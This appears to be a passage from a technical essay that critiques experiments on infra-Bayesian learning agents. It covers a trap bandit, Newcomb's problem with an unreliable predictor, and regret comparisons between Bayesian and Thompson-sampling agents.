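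That defence is too strong. The agent fails to learn because it has only one description, and it could have more. Suppose it added "the first arm pays with a probability of at least 0.6 on every round". An agent with low regret against both descriptions would try the first arm and stay with it while its average reward remained near or above 0.6. An adversary could lure the agent to that arm and then cut the reward, but the agent would leave after a shortfall that is small relative to the length of a long run. In return for that risk, it could gain 0.2 a round.

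The third experiment is Newcomb's problem with an unreliable predictor. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, one-boxing has an expected payoff of $10\alpha$ and two-boxing has $10(1-\alpha)+1$, so the two are equal at $\alpha=0.55$. The agent one-boxed above this accuracy and two-boxed below it, which is optimal. But Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn and faced no Knightian uncertainty. Any program that computed each policy's expected payoff from the same information would have made the same choices. Aryal and colleagues also report optimal behaviour in a few similar games, some of which require a random policy.

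### The trap bandit and its priors

Only the fourth experiment combines learning with Knightian uncertainty. It uses the earlier problem with safe and risky worlds, in which the arm that gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, rather than the one with probability 0.3, may also give −1000. "Trap" has a weaker meaning here than before, because the agent can still choose freely after a catastrophe.

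Aryal and colleagues don't state how likely a catastrophe is or how many rounds each run has, but their results fit a probability of 0.01 per pull and 100 rounds per run. The trapped arm's expected reward is then 0.7 − 10 = −9.3 in a risky world, 9.6 less than the other arm's 0.3. In a safe world its expected reward is 0.7, 0.4 more than the other arm's.

With these two figures we can read the median regrets as numbers of pulls. The infra-Bayesian agent's 9.6 in mostly risky worlds is one pull of the trapped arm. Its 39.6 in mostly safe worlds means it chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It had learned which arm gave higher rewards, and avoided that arm for this reason. The Bayesian agent whose prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1% had a median of 609.6 in mostly risky worlds, or more than 60 pulls of the trapped arm. This is about what we would expect if it kept pulling that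 arm until its first catastrophe. It had a catastrophe in 65% of runs, and 100 pulls with a 1% risk each would produce at least one in 63% of runs.

The experiment makes the Bayesian method look more fragile than it is. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives risky worlds a probability of $r$ and considers only the next reward. Compared with the worse arm, the better-paying arm has an expected advantage of

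$$0.4(1-r)-9.6r=0.4-10r,$$

which is negative once $r$ exceeds 0.04. The threshold is the same if the agent isn't yet sure which arm is which. So a Bayesian agent becomes cautious as soon as it gives risky worlds a probability of more than about 4%. Aryal and colleagues tested only priors of 1% and 99%. A Bayesian with no idea how common risky worlds are would hardly choose 1%, and with a prior of 10% or 50% it would have avoided the trap much as the infra-Bayesian agent did.

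The infra-Bayesian agent behaved like a Bayesian that is certain the world is risky, because the risky world is the worse case for any arm that might be the trapped one. This explains why, in mostly risky worlds, it matched the Bayesian with the 99% prior, even in the 95th percentile of regret, which was 144 for both.

The experiments also included Thompson sampling, in which a Bayesian agent draws a hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. This hardly helped with the 1% prior, where the median regret was still 595.2. With the correct prior, Thompson sampling raised the median regret to 28.8, because the random draws sometimes led the agent to the trapped arm.

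Which agent is better depends on how common risky worlds are. If we treat the medians in the earlier table as typical losses, the infra-Bayesian agent does better on average than the Bayesian with the 1% prior once more than about 6% of worlds are risky. Below that, it loses more through caution than it saves by preventing catastrophes. The experiment includes only shares of 1% and 99%, so it leaves out the range where the choice is difficult.

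Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agent's regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best policy for the true world, so an agent that always avoids the better arm in a safe world can't improve. The agent learns which arm is which, but it treats "safe or risky" as one partial description and never tries to find out whether the narrower description "safe" is true.

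An optimistic learner such as IUCB would treat "safe" and "risky" as separate descriptions. It would start by assuming that the world is safe and pull the better-paying arm until a catastrophe proved it wrong. In a risky world this takes 100 pulls on average and adds about 960 in regret, or only about 0.001 a round over a million rounds. In a safe world the agent would keep the full 0.7. Over 100 rounds, however, the same strategy is as reckless as the Bayesian with the 1% prior. An agent that has only a short time, or must avoid even one catastrophe, is better off with the single wide description, despite its regret.
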